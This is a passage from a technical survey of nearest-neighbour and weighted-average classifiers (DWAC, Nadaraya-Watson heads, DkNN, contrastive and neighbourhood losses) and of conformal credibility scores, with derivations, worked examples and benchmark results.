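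The sum runs over a support set, the stored examples that take part in the average. In training, Wang and Sabuncu usually drew ten random images as the support set for each image, making sure that its class was among them. The size of the set matters. With a fixed budget of 40 comparisons per step on a dataset of bird photographs, the error rate was 46.6% for four images with ten support images each. It rose to 58.2% for twenty images with two each, probably because two images offer too few wrong classes to compare against. After training, the user can choose among four kinds of support set:

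- The full set contains every training image.
- A random set contains $k$ images from each class.
- A cluster set contains $k$ averages per class, which a clustering algorithm computes from the representations of the training images.
- A closest-cluster set contains the real training image nearest to each of these averages.

The table compares the full set with a softmax for ResNet-18, a standard image network. Wang and Sabuncu trained the network from random starting weights, which helps explain the high error rates. All errors are percentages.

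| Dataset | Training images | Error rate, softmax | Error rate, full set | Calibration error, softmax | Calibration error, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 50,000 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Bird-200 | 5,794 | 49.8 | 47.0 | 20.2 | 3.3 |
| Dog-120 | 12,000 | 37.4 | 38.1 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| Flower-102 | 2,040 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| Aircraft-100 | 3,334 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 24.6 | 9.2 |

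The head was better calibrated on the four datasets whose classes differ only slightly, such as bird species, and worse on CIFAR-100. A second network, DenseNet-121, showed the same pattern. Wang and Sabuncu suggest that when classes look alike, an image is similar to examples of several classes, so the weights spread out and the probabilities become less extreme.

Training may account for some of the calibration gap. The softmax network went through the bird photographs 200 times, while the Nadaraya-Watson network classified each one only about 28 times, and long training tends to make a network overconfident. The Nadaraya-Watson network's advantage also mostly disappears after temperature scaling. On Bird-200, scaling cut the softmax's calibration error from 20.2% to 2.7%, compared with 2.5% for a scaled Nadaraya-Watson head with one cluster average per class. On Aircraft-100, the scaled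 softmax had the lower error, 4.4% against 5.2%.

Another way to make the probabilities more trustworthy is to state how far off they could be. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) derives bounds on this error for a Nadaraya-Watson classifier. An appendix extends the bounds to kernels that never reach zero, such as the Gaussian, if the inputs are bounded.

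### What a smaller support set costs

Using one cluster average per class is about as accurate as using the whole training set. On Bird-200, its error rate was 46.6%, against 47.0% for the full set and 51.5% for one random image per class. It also reduced prediction time from 7.76 milliseconds with the full set to 4.05, close to the softmax's 4.00. On iNaturalist, which has 10,000 species and 500,000 training images, ten averages per class gave an error rate of 42.5%, against 43.7% for the softmax.

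A class average doesn't correspond to any single training image, so there is no example to show the user. With one average per class, the head works much like an ordinary classifier that stores one list of numbers per class. The closest-cluster set uses real images and is only slightly less accurate, with an error rate of 47.8% on Bird-200. These images are typical of their class, but they may look quite unlike the image the user wants explained.

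Wang and Sabuncu suggest using cluster averages for routine predictions and the full training set for the few that need a closer look. The two methods can give different predictions, and then the examples from the full set explain a prediction that the routine system did not make.

Choosing the support set can also change what the network learns. Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head*, trained a network on tissue images from several hospitals that stain their samples differently. An ordinary network can learn to associate a hospital's stain with tumors if that hospital has more tumor cases. Wang and colleagues drew each support set from a single hospital, with equal numbers of tumor and healthy images. The tumor and healthy images in each set then share the hospital's usual stain, so the stain doesn't help to tell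 them apart.

On images from a hospital that was not in the training data, accuracy rose from 70.3% with ordinary training to 80.0%. Balancing the classes without separating the hospitals gave only 72.0%. The best competing method reached 79.9%, so the gain is not unique to weighted averaging. On satellite images with 62 types of land use, the competing method was more accurate, 40.1% to 38.2%. Wang and colleagues expect their method to do worse when some classes have few or no examples in a given region, as in that dataset.

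### The influence of one support example

Because the prediction is an average, it is easy to compute what it would have been without a particular support example. Let $f^y$ be the probability of the true class $y$, and let $w_s$ be the weight of example $s$, which has label $y_s$. Removing $s$ takes $w_s$ away from the true class if $y_s=y$, and takes nothing from it otherwise. The remaining weights add up to $1-w_s$, so they have to be divided by that amount:

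$$f^y_{-s}=\frac{f^y-w_s\,\mathbb{I}(y_s=y)}{1-w_s}.$$

Wang and Sabuncu define support influence as the resulting increase in the log loss:

$$I_s=-\log f^y_{-s}+\log f^y=\log\frac{f^y(1-w_s)}{f^y-w_s\,\mathbb{I}(y_s=y)}.$$

A positive value means that the example helped the prediction. In the DWAC example with three training examples, if the true class is A, the values are:

| Example removed | Share of weight | P(A) without it | Influence |
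|---|---|---|---|
| Closest A | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.415 |
| Second A | 0.243 | 0.679 | 0.109 |
| B | 0.243 | 1.000 | −0.278 |

Wang and Sabuncu prove that support influence always rises with weight among examples of the correct class and falls as weight rises among all the others. Once the user has separated these two groups, the weights are therefore enough to rank the examples in each by influence. Support influence also requires the true label, so it can find faults only in cases where the answer is known. In one such case, the network mistook a Barberton daisy for a sunflower. The most harmful support images were sunflowers of similar color and shape, and the most helpful were Barberton daisies of other colors.

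The formula is exact only for the last step, because it treats the network as fixed even though the removed example also helped train it. Influence functions are meant to estimate the example's effect on training, but they need approximations that may fail for deep networks.

Removing one example at a time can also hide the effect of duplicates. If two nearly identical photographs both support a prediction, removing either one changes little, even if removing both would reverse it. Shapley values account for this by averaging the effect of adding an example over many possible subsets of the others. Computing them by brute force is impractical for a large dataset, but *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives an efficient exact method for weighted averages of the $K$ nearest neighbors, if the weights take a limited number of values. After sorting,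 its running time grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

### Differences from DkNN

DkNN searches every layer, while DWAC and the Nadaraya-Watson head use only the last. Using only the last layer avoids the noisy votes of early layers and most of the storage, but it cannot show whether the input was close to examples of another class in an earlier layer. DkNN also gives each of its $k$ neighbors an equal vote, whereas DWAC weights every training example.

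The other main difference is in training. DWAC requires a new network, but its training rewards the same weighted average that later makes the predictions. Several experiments suggest that this match helps:

- On the bird, dog and flower datasets, Wang and Sabuncu found that the ten closest training images had the right label more often in their network than in the softmax network.
- Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, trained a linear version of the method on 27 tabular datasets. Predicting with the weighted average used in training, instead of an equal vote among neighbors, improved its average rank among six methods from 3.19 to 2.96.
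- *GraphNNK* (2026) replaced the output layer of a trained molecule classifier with weighted neighbor labels. On the final version of the network, this generally did worse than the original output layer.

The first result has a simple explanation, since only the Nadaraya-Watson network's training directly rewarded bringing images of the same class together. The gain in the second result is small, and the third covers a single dataset.

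A large pretrained network can do well without such training, but the weights then need to be chosen carefully. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) averaged the labels of ImageNet photographs using an unchanged DINOv2. With equal votes or weights based on distance, accuracy fell as they included more neighbors, because distant ones counted too much. Giving the $r$-th closest neighbor a weight of $1/(2+r)$ avoided this. The nearest neighbor then counts 34 times as much as the hundredth, whatever their distances. At its best, this rule classified 83.6% of the test photographs correctly.

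Geirhos and colleagues also added 64 new classes by storing labeled examples of them, without any training. The system classified about 87% of the new test images correctly, and its accuracy on the original classes barely changed. A softmax classifier would have needed new output weights.

### Newer versions for tabular data

DWAC's weakest result was on a tabular dataset, but later work shows that weighted averaging can do well on such data. ModernNCA, the main method of Ye and colleagues, is nearly the same as DWAC, but it draws its comparison examples from a random part of the whole training set instead of the minibatch, and it uses plain distance, which worked better than squared distance. Comparing against 30% to 50% of the training set at each step gave better results than using all of it. Across 300 datasets, ModernNCA beat CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, on 114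 and tied on 81. ModernNCA also encodes numerical columns more richly than DWAC did, so these results aren't due to the averaging rule alone.

Tabular foundation models need no training on the user's data. Their developers train them on huge numbers of artificial datasets. The models can then take in a new labeled table and classify further rows. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the output layers of one such model, TabICL, with a weighted average of the table's labels. On 55 datasets, the version with a Gaussian kernel was 82.87% accurate, compared with 82.91% for a similar model with an ordinary output network.

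Miftachov and colleagues also measured how many examples a user would have to read. Their measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w)=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i w_i\log w_i\Bigr).$$

If $n$ examples share the weight equally, the perplexity is $n$. The weights in the three-example DWAC case, 0.514, 0.243 and 0.243, have a perplexity of 2.8. With the Gaussian kernel, perplexity averaged 29% of the training set, so a prediction from a table of 10,000 rows would typically depend on the equivalent of about 2,900 equally weighted rows. Using only the five nearest rows makes the explanation readable, but accuracy drops to 81.28%, compared with 82.79% when each dataset determines the number of neighbors.

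The weights in this model are also harder to interpret than DWAC's. The model uses the labels of the whole table to compute the final representations, so changing one label can change every row's representation and all the weights. The support influence formula would no longer be exact, because it requires the other examples to keep their relative weights.

The weights also don't show how the original model worked, because neighbor voting can match a model's predictions even when the model doesn't look up neighbors itself. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that voting among neighbors in the final representation of TabICLv2, a later version, matched the model's prediction for about 94% of test rows. But the model's attention, which combines information from different rows, had almost no correlation with the distances between them.

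A list of similar rows also doesn't show which columns mattered. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses the neighbors to fit a small linear formula for each new row, which corrects a formula shared by the whole dataset. The coefficients give each column's exact contribution to the class score. Over 386 evaluations, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2. The method fits its formulas to TabICLv2's predicted probabilities instead of the true labels, and the formulas do not explain why the model represents those rows as similar.

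## Training a network so that neighbors share a label

Unlike DWAC's training, softmax training depends only on the gaps between class scores, so examples of the same class can stay far apart. In the cat-and-dog example, photograph A at (1, 3) gets a softmax confidence of 0.88 in "cat". A photograph of another cat at (101, 103) would get the same confidence and the same loss, even though it is 141 units away.

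Larger networks leave more room for such differences. In the ImageNet network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, the gaps between class scores depend on at most 999 of the 4,096 directions in the last hidden layer, so a photograph's representation can move along at least 3,097 others without changing the prediction. Softmax training often brings examples of the same class together anyway, but several other objectives reward this directly.

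### Neighborhood components analysis

Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues (2004), in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, multiply every input by a learned matrix $A$, chosen so that the training examples classify each other well. They could not use the number of nearest-neighbor errors as the training objective. This number stays the same under most small changes to $A$ and then jumps when a neighbor changes, so it has no useful gradient. Instead, each example $i$ picks another example $j$ at random and copies its label, with closer examples more likely:

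$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert Ax_i-Ax_j\rVert^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert Ax_i-Ax_k\rVert^2)},\qquad p_i=\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}p_{ij}.$$

The probability of copying the right label is $p_i$. Training maximizes either $\sum_i p_i$, the expected number of correct labels, or $\sum_i\log p_i$.

The DWAC loss is the average of $-\log p_i$ within a minibatch, with a neural network in place of $A$, so minimizing it amounts to maximizing the second objective.

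The logarithm emphasizes badly placed examples more. Raising $p_i$ from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to the second objective, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.02. Both changes add 0.01 to the first objective. An example with a wrong label can therefore have a large effect on DWAC's training. Goldberger and colleagues tried both objectives and found very similar results on their small datasets.

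Either objective can be high even when a class forms several distant clusters, because each example needs only some close neighbors with its label. In one test, five classes formed concentric rings in two dimensions, and a third dimension contained only noise. Neighborhood components analysis found the plane of the rings, while principal component analysis kept the noise because it selects the directions of greatest variation.

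Large-margin nearest-neighbor learning, described by Weinberger and Saul in 2009, also learns a linear map. It first chooses a few same-class neighbors for each example, usually the closest ones. Training moves these neighbors closer to the example and penalizes any example of another class unless its squared distance is at least 1 greater than theirs. If a cat's chosen neighbor is at a squared distance of 2, a dog at 2.5 adds a penalty of 0.5, and a dog at 3 or more adds none.

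### Separating or mixing classes in hidden layers

The soft nearest neighbor loss applies the same idea to any layer. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, added a temperature $T$ to an earlier version. For a batch of $b$ examples with representations $x_i$, the loss is

$$\ell(T)=-\frac{1}{b}\sum_i\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T)}.$$

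With $T=1$ in the final representation, this is the DWAC loss. As in the Nadaraya-Watson head, a low temperature gives more weight to the closest examples. Suppose a cat's only neighbors are another cat at a squared distance of 1 and a dog at a squared distance of 2. Its loss is 0.31 at $T=1$ and nearly zero at $T=0.1$. At $T=100$ the loss is 0.69, about the same as if the other cat and the dog were equally close. Frosst and colleagues use gradient descent to find the temperature that gives the lowest loss.

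They first used the loss to measure how well each layer of a softmax network separates the classes of CIFAR-10. Early in training, every layer in the last block separated the classes. Later in training, all but the final layer mixed them again, probably because these layers had come to represent features that several classes share, such as fur or wheels.

Frosst and colleagues then trained networks to mix the classes in their hidden layers by maximizing the soft nearest neighbor loss there while minimizing the usual softmax loss. Average accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST, from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion MNIST and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. The networks used no other method to limit overfitting, so the gain might be smaller in a network that already uses one.

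Mixing classes can also make DkNN better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. If a hidden layer contains only tight single-class clusters, an unfamiliar input that lands near one of them has neighbors that all share one label. In a mixed layer, such an input tends to have fewer neighbors from the predicted class than ordinary inputs do. In tests with images altered to fool the network, DkNN's credibility scores tracked its accuracy more closely when the network had been trained to mix classes.

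The evidence on ordinary out-of-distribution inputs is weaker. Frosst and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 photographs to networks trained on house numbers. The standard network placed the photographs among the digits, while the mixed network placed them in a separate cluster. But this result comes from a two-dimensional plot of the class scores, which doesn't show what share of the photographs DkNN would detect, and most of DkNN's votes come from earlier layers.

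### Supervised contrastive learning

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, make two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it. They train the network to give all the copies from one class similar representations. The representations $z_i$ have length one, so their products are cosine similarities, and the loss for copy $i$ is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

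Here $P(i)$ contains the other copies with the same label in the batch, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Neighborhood components analysis adds up the same-class weights before taking the logarithm, so a few close neighbors are enough to keep the loss low. Supervised contrastive learning takes a logarithm for each same-class example separately, so a single distant one adds a large penalty to the loss.

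Using a linear classifier trained on the finished representations, Khosla and colleagues reached 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet with this formula and 67.4% with the sum inside the logarithm. *UniMoCo* (2021) compared each image with a queue of about 65,000 others, instead of a batch of 6,144, and found a gap of only about 1 point. Much of the original gap may therefore be due to the smaller batch.

The formula also has a side effect. Its denominator includes every other example of the same class, so training can push members of a class apart. Feeney and Hughes (2023), in *SINCERE*, correct this by keeping only the same-class example in the numerator and the examples of other classes:

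$$L_i^{\text{SINCERE}}=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)+\sum_{n:\,y_n\neq y_i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_n/\tau)}.$$

Suppose a batch contains the cat in question, two nearby cats with a weight of 1 each, and a dog with a weight of 0.01.

| Weights of the other two cats | Sum inside the logarithm | Supervised contrastive | SINCERE |
|---|---|---|---|
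| 1 and 1 | 0.005 | 0.698 | 0.010 |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 0.010 | 4.615 | 2.313 |

With the sum inside the logarithm, the distant cat barely changes the loss, while the other two losses penalize it heavily. In the first row, both cats are close and the dog is far away, but the supervised contrastive loss is still 0.698 because the denominator for each cat also includes the other cat.

Feeney and Hughes trained ResNet-50 networks with both losses on 32 × 32 pixel images. For each test image, they found the most similar training image from the same class and the most similar one from any other class. The margin is the difference between the median similarities of these two groups.

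| Dataset | Margin, supervised contrastive | Margin, SINCERE | Accuracy with 5 neighbors, supervised contrastive | Accuracy with 5 neighbors, SINCERE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | 0.410 | 0.972 | 92.15% | 92.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.270 | 0.854 | 95.57% | 95.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.438 | 0.454 | 76.31% | 76.13% |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.026 | 0.154 | 72.16% | 71.36% |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. Which neighbors are closest depends only on the order of the distances, so a wider margin doesn't necessarily change the vote. The margin could matter more for a classifier like DWAC, which adds up the weights of many distant examples.

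### Learning weights for features and examples

The objectives so far change where the examples lie. NN-kNN also learns how much each stored example counts and which features matter when comparing an input with it. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, compute the score of class $k$ roughly as follows:

$$s_k=\sum_{c:\,y_c=k}v_c\;\sigma^*\Bigl(r_c-\sum_j u_{cj}\,\delta_j\Bigr).$$

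For each stored example $c$, $\delta_j$ is its distance from the input on feature $j$, and $u_{cj}$ is the importance of that feature. The function $\sigma^*$ is close to 1 when the input is identical to the example and close to 0 once the weighted distance exceeds the radius $r_c$. The weight $v_c$ sets how much the example adds to its class. Training adjusts $u$, $r$ and $v$. An input far from all the examples activates almost none of them, whereas an ordinary $k$-nearest-neighbor vote always counts $k$ labels.

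Separate feature weights for every example would require many parameters, so NN-kNN gives each example a mix of a few shared sets of weights. In an artificial dataset, one feature determined the class in part of the space and another determined it elsewhere. NN-kNN reached 76.4% accuracy with one set of weights and 92.3% with four, while an ordinary neural network reached 67.3%.

On images, the learned weights worked well only if the network was trained together with them.

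| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| NN-kNN, trained together with the network | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| NN-kNN on the ordinary network's fixed representations | 58.5% | 75.0% |
| Plain neighbor vote on the same fixed representations | 64.7% | 86.9% |

These networks are small. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Ye, Leake and colleagues used test accuracy to decide when to stop training. They attribute the poor results on fixed representations to overfitting. NN-kNN also compared each input with only a sample of the training images, while the plain vote used all of them.

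The examples NN-kNN displays can be misleading. For the film review "I loved looking at this movie", it correctly predicted "positive". The two most activated sentences had the labels "very positive" and "negative", so other sentences must have determined the prediction. The same thing happened in another of the three explanations that Ye, Leake and colleagues printed. They left a formal test of interpretability to later work.

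### Unanimous votes and informative neighbors

Training that pulls the representations of a class together makes neighbor votes more unanimous, but it can also erase differences within the class. If every cat image had the same representation, the choice of which one to show as the nearest neighbor would be arbitrary.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa et al., 2020) proposes a test for this problem. A network is trained on broad classes, such as animals and vehicles, and the test checks whether the training example most similar to an input also belongs to the same narrower class. Showing a frog to explain why a cat was classified as an animal fails the test. Suppose the network gave all animals in CIFAR-10 one representation and all vehicles another. Every vote between "animal" and "vehicle" could be unanimous and correct, yet the nearest example would belong to the same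 narrower class only 20% of the time (one time in six for the six animal classes and one time in four for the four vehicle classes).

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a closely related experiment in *Perfectly Balanced*. They trained networks on broad labels, then trained a linear classifier on the finished representations to predict narrow labels. The table compares supervised contrastive learning with a contrastive method that uses no labels and with their own method, which pushes different images of a class apart and adds a second representation trained to reconstruct the image.

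| Dataset | Broad classes | Narrow classes | No labels | Supervised contrastive | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 77.6% | 51.8% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 60.5% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| MNIST | 2 | 10 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 44.9% | 43.9% | 49.6% |

Supervised contrastive learning lost the most detail on CIFAR-10, where ten kinds of object were grouped into only two broad classes. Its accuracy on the ten kinds was still 51.8%, well above the 20% expected if the classes had collapsed completely.

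A linear classifier can pick up faint differences that have little effect on distances, so these figures don't measure how often the nearest neighbor would be of the right kind. In a second experiment, which is closer to a neighbor search, Chen and colleagues clustered the representations to find hidden subgroups, such as birds of one type photographed against an unusual background. On the bird dataset, supervised contrastive learning scored 47.1 out of 100 at recovering the subgroups, and their method scored 59.0. On skin lesions the scores were much closer, at 92.5 and 93.8.

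Spreading a class out does not by itself make the neighbors informative. If two cats swapped positions, a loss computed only from positions and labels would stay the same. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds even for their loss with the added spread, if the network is flexible enough to place each example anywhere. The same reasoning applies to neighborhood components analysis and the DWAC loss. Whether similar-looking cats end up together depends on the network's structure and the random alterations used in training. Removing these alterations lowered accuracy on the narrow classes by 35.4 points.

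Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, study losses that mix a supervised part with one that treats each image separately. They prove that in the best arrangement, all pairs of examples within a class are equally similar, and the mix determines how similar. So even if the class does not collapse, no cat in this arrangement is closer to a given cat than any other. The proof assumes that the representation has nearly as many dimensions as there are training examples, but real networks usually have far fewer.

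Lee and colleagues note that ordinary supervised training can also collapse each class to a point, an effect called neural collapse, so keeping the softmax does not reliably avoid the problem. Losses with the sum inside the logarithm may preserve more of the structure within a class. When Frosst and colleagues minimized one such loss, the soft nearest neighbor loss, on artificial points, classes that started as two clusters stayed that way.

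A designer could also use a second network, trained without labels, to choose the examples to display. Those examples might look more like the input, but they would only illustrate the prediction.

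## Credibility scores and how they differ from softmax confidence

In the earlier DkNN example, four of the 15 neighbor votes went against "cat". That is a warning if cat photographs usually get no opposing votes in that network, but a good result if they usually get six. DkNN and DWAC both account for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new input's score with the scores of labeled examples kept out of training.

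### From scores to p-values

The inductive version of conformal prediction works with a network that has already finished training. One sets aside $n$ labeled examples as a calibration set and computes the nonconformity score $\alpha_i$ of each one with its correct label. For a new input $x$, one computes the score of every candidate label $j$. The p-value of the label is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high:

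$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{n}.$$

Suppose the calibration set has 20 examples, with scores of eight 0s, four 1s, three 2s, two 4s, and 6, 9 and 12.

| Label | Nonconformity score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | p-value with the plus-one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| Dog | 12 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Fox | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 |

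Credibility is the largest p-value, which is 0.25 in this example. Conformal confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, which gives 0.95. A quarter of the calibration examples had at least four votes against their correct label, so four opposing votes are more than usual but not rare.

The calibration examples must not come from the training set. A training example would be among its own nearest neighbors in every layer, so its score would be too low.

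### The coverage guarantee

The user can also turn the p-values into a set of labels instead of a single prediction by choosing an error rate $\varepsilon$. The set contains every label with a p-value above $\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives only "cat", $\varepsilon=0.01$ gives "cat" and "dog", and $\varepsilon=0.3$ gives an empty set. Credibility is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the set is empty.

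Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. It assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The exact guarantee also requires a small correction to the p-value:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{1+|\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{n+1}.$$

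This works because exchangeability makes the new input's score for its correct label equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions when ranked with the $n$ calibration scores. The p-value can be $\varepsilon$ or less only if the new score is among the highest $\varepsilon(n+1)$, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

In *Averaging of Conformity Scores for Classification*, Luo and Zhou (2024) build the same correction into a cutoff. The cutoff is the calibration score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$ rounded up. With $n=20$ calibration examples and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is the 19th smallest score, which is 9. Only "cat" scores 9 or less, so the cutoff gives the same set as the p-values.

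The DkNN and DWAC papers both leave out the correction. With 20 calibration examples and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the error rate could then be as high as 2/21, or 9.5%. With the 750 examples that Papernot and McDaniel used for MNIST, it is at most 5.06%, so the omission hardly matters.

Reusing the calibration data is a more serious problem. Card and colleagues also used their calibration set to decide when to stop training. This favors networks that happen to do well on the calibration examples, so the scores of those examples may be slightly too low. Luo and Zhou note that tuning and calibrating on the same data requires stronger assumptions. The guarantee is that at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the label sets will contain the correct label. On Fashion MNIST, the share that did was close to $1-\varepsilon$ but did not exceed it. The small shortfall may come from the reuse or from chance.

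The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. With ten equally common classes, coverage of 95% could mean 100% in nine classes and 50% in the tenth. The guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, however poor, because a poor score can meet it with large prediction sets. A better score gives smaller sets at the same error rate.

### A p-value is not the probability of being right

A credibility of 0.25 means that a quarter of the calibration examples fit their own labels at least as badly as the photograph fits "cat". It does not mean that "cat" has a 25% chance of being correct. If the network is 99% accurate, most photographs with a credibility of 0.25 are probably classified correctly.

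Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is never smaller than the p-value of the correct label $y$. Therefore

$$P\bigl(\max_j p_j(x)\le\varepsilon\bigr)\le P\bigl(p_y(x)\le\varepsilon\bigr)\le\varepsilon.$$

At most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs have a credibility of $\varepsilon$ or less. Without the plus-one correction, this fraction can be very slightly higher. If the classifier is nearly always right and its scores rarely tie, credibility is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of ordinary inputs fall below 0.1 and about half below 0.5. Card and colleagues expect this pattern for DWAC. DkNN's scores are whole numbers and often tie, which raises credibility. In the example, 40% of the calibration examples have no opposing votes, and any new input without opposing votes gets a credibility of 1.

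Papernot and McDaniel judged credibility by a standard meant for probabilities. They grouped test images by credibility and plotted the accuracy of each group in a reliability diagram. Ideally, they wrote, accuracy would match credibility, so the points would lie on the diagonal. By this standard the softmax looked better than DkNN on all three datasets. In DkNN's defense, they pointed out that the softmax gave almost every test image a confidence above 0.8, while credibility scores covered the whole range on datasets with many difficult images, such as SVHN.

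Neither observation is very informative about DkNN. On MNIST, DkNN misclassified 0.9% of the test images. If its credibility scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every error scored below 0.1, accuracy in the lowest group would still be 91%, far above the roughly 5% needed to match the diagonal. The wide spread is also expected of p-values, and giving each input a random score, regardless of its label, would produce the same even spread. A better test would measure what share of the errors has low credibility.

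Conformal confidence has a similar problem. Card and colleagues expect 92% of predictions with a conformal confidence of 0.92 to be correct, but the method guarantees only that at most 8% of all inputs are both misclassified and have a conformal confidence of 0.92 or more. This is because the correct label's p-value is at most the second-largest one when a prediction is wrong. If only a tenth of all inputs had such high confidence, up to 80% of those inputs could in principle be misclassified.

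Credibility can still help find suspicious labels. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images whose DkNN label had high credibility but differed from the dataset's label. The images they printed from MNIST and SVHN were mislabeled or ambiguous, including a handwritten 4 labeled 9. They found no mislabeled images in the traffic-sign dataset.

### Counting votes or adding up weights

DkNN's credibility can be low for two different reasons, because the number of votes is fixed. Every vote for "dog" is a vote against "cat", so the two labels cannot both fit well. Suppose a photograph gets eight votes for cat and seven for dog. The scores are 7 for cat and 8 for dog. For each label, two of the 20 calibration scores are at least as high, so both p-values are 0.10. Credibility is therefore 0.10, and conformal confidence is 0.90 despite the nearly even vote. The photograph might show an animal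 that looks like both a cat and a dog, or a truck whose neighbors happen to be a mixture of the two.

The votes also aren't weighted by distance. An image of a truck far from all the training examples would get a credibility of 1 if its nearest neighbors in every layer were all images of cats.

DWAC's nonconformity score avoids both problems by using the total weight of a class before the division that turns weights into probabilities:

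$$\eta(x,k)=-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{I}(y_i=k)\,w(h,h_i).$$

The minus sign makes the score higher when the training examples of class $k$ are farther away. In the earlier DWAC example with three training examples, class A has a total weight of 1.147 and a probability of 0.757. Adding 9 to every squared distance multiplies each weight by $e^{-9}$, or about 0.00012. The probability of A stays at 0.757, but its total weight falls to about 0.00014. If calibration examples usually have much larger totals, the p-value will be close to zero.

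An input close to training examples of both classes gets a large total weight for each. Its credibility is therefore high and its conformal confidence is low, so a user can tell it apart from an input far from all training examples.

Card and colleagues also tried a simpler nonconformity score, the negative of the predicted probability, which works for any classifier that outputs probabilities. With this score, softmax and DWAC networks gave nearly identical label sets on Fashion MNIST. The total-weight score produced slightly more sets that were empty or had several labels, so it is a little less efficient on ordinary inputs.

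### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

The coverage guarantee limits how often ordinary inputs get low credibility. It does not cover out-of-distribution inputs, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration set. Only experiments can show whether these inputs get low credibility. Papernot and McDaniel compared average credibility with average softmax confidence on four sets of unfamiliar images.

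| Network trained on | Images shown | DkNN credibility | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST (letters in computer fonts) | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | MNIST digits turned by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | SVHN digits turned by 45° | 18% | 33% |

They concluded that credibility was better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, but the table compares credibility, which is a p-value, with softmax confidence, which is a probability. With ten classes, softmax confidence cannot fall below 10%, whereas credibility can be zero. On ordinary images, average credibility should be about 50% or more, while softmax confidence was almost always above 80%. Softmax confidence averaged only 33% on the letters, so a simple threshold on it might also have detected many of them.

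The averages also don't show how many images DkNN would detect. An average credibility of 6% guarantees only that at least 40% of the letters scored below 10%. A fair comparison would set both methods to reject the same share of ordinary images and then count how many unfamiliar ones each rejects.

Card and colleagues made a fairer comparison by converting the softmax probabilities into conformal p-values too. In one test, they trained both networks on the Covertype data without Krummholz, one of its seven forest types, and then showed them Krummholz examples. Average credibility was 0.9 for the softmax network and 0.2 for DWAC. Ordinary inputs should average about 0.5, so the softmax scores made the unseen forest type look more typical than the types the network was trained on. Both networks classified almost all of the Krummholz examples as spruce or fir.

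The other two tests showed smaller differences. When networks trained on Fashion MNIST received handwritten digits, both kinds gave low credibility to the vast majority of them, with DWAC's values closer to zero. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 received pictures from Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, the two kinds had quite similar distributions of credibility. Many of these pictures may have been fairly similar to the training images, because CIFAR-10 is a labeled selection from that collection.

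The methods compared differed in both the network and the nonconformity score. The score probably explains most of DWAC's advantage, since Card and colleagues note that DWAC's probabilities, like a softmax's, are often high on unfamiliar inputs.

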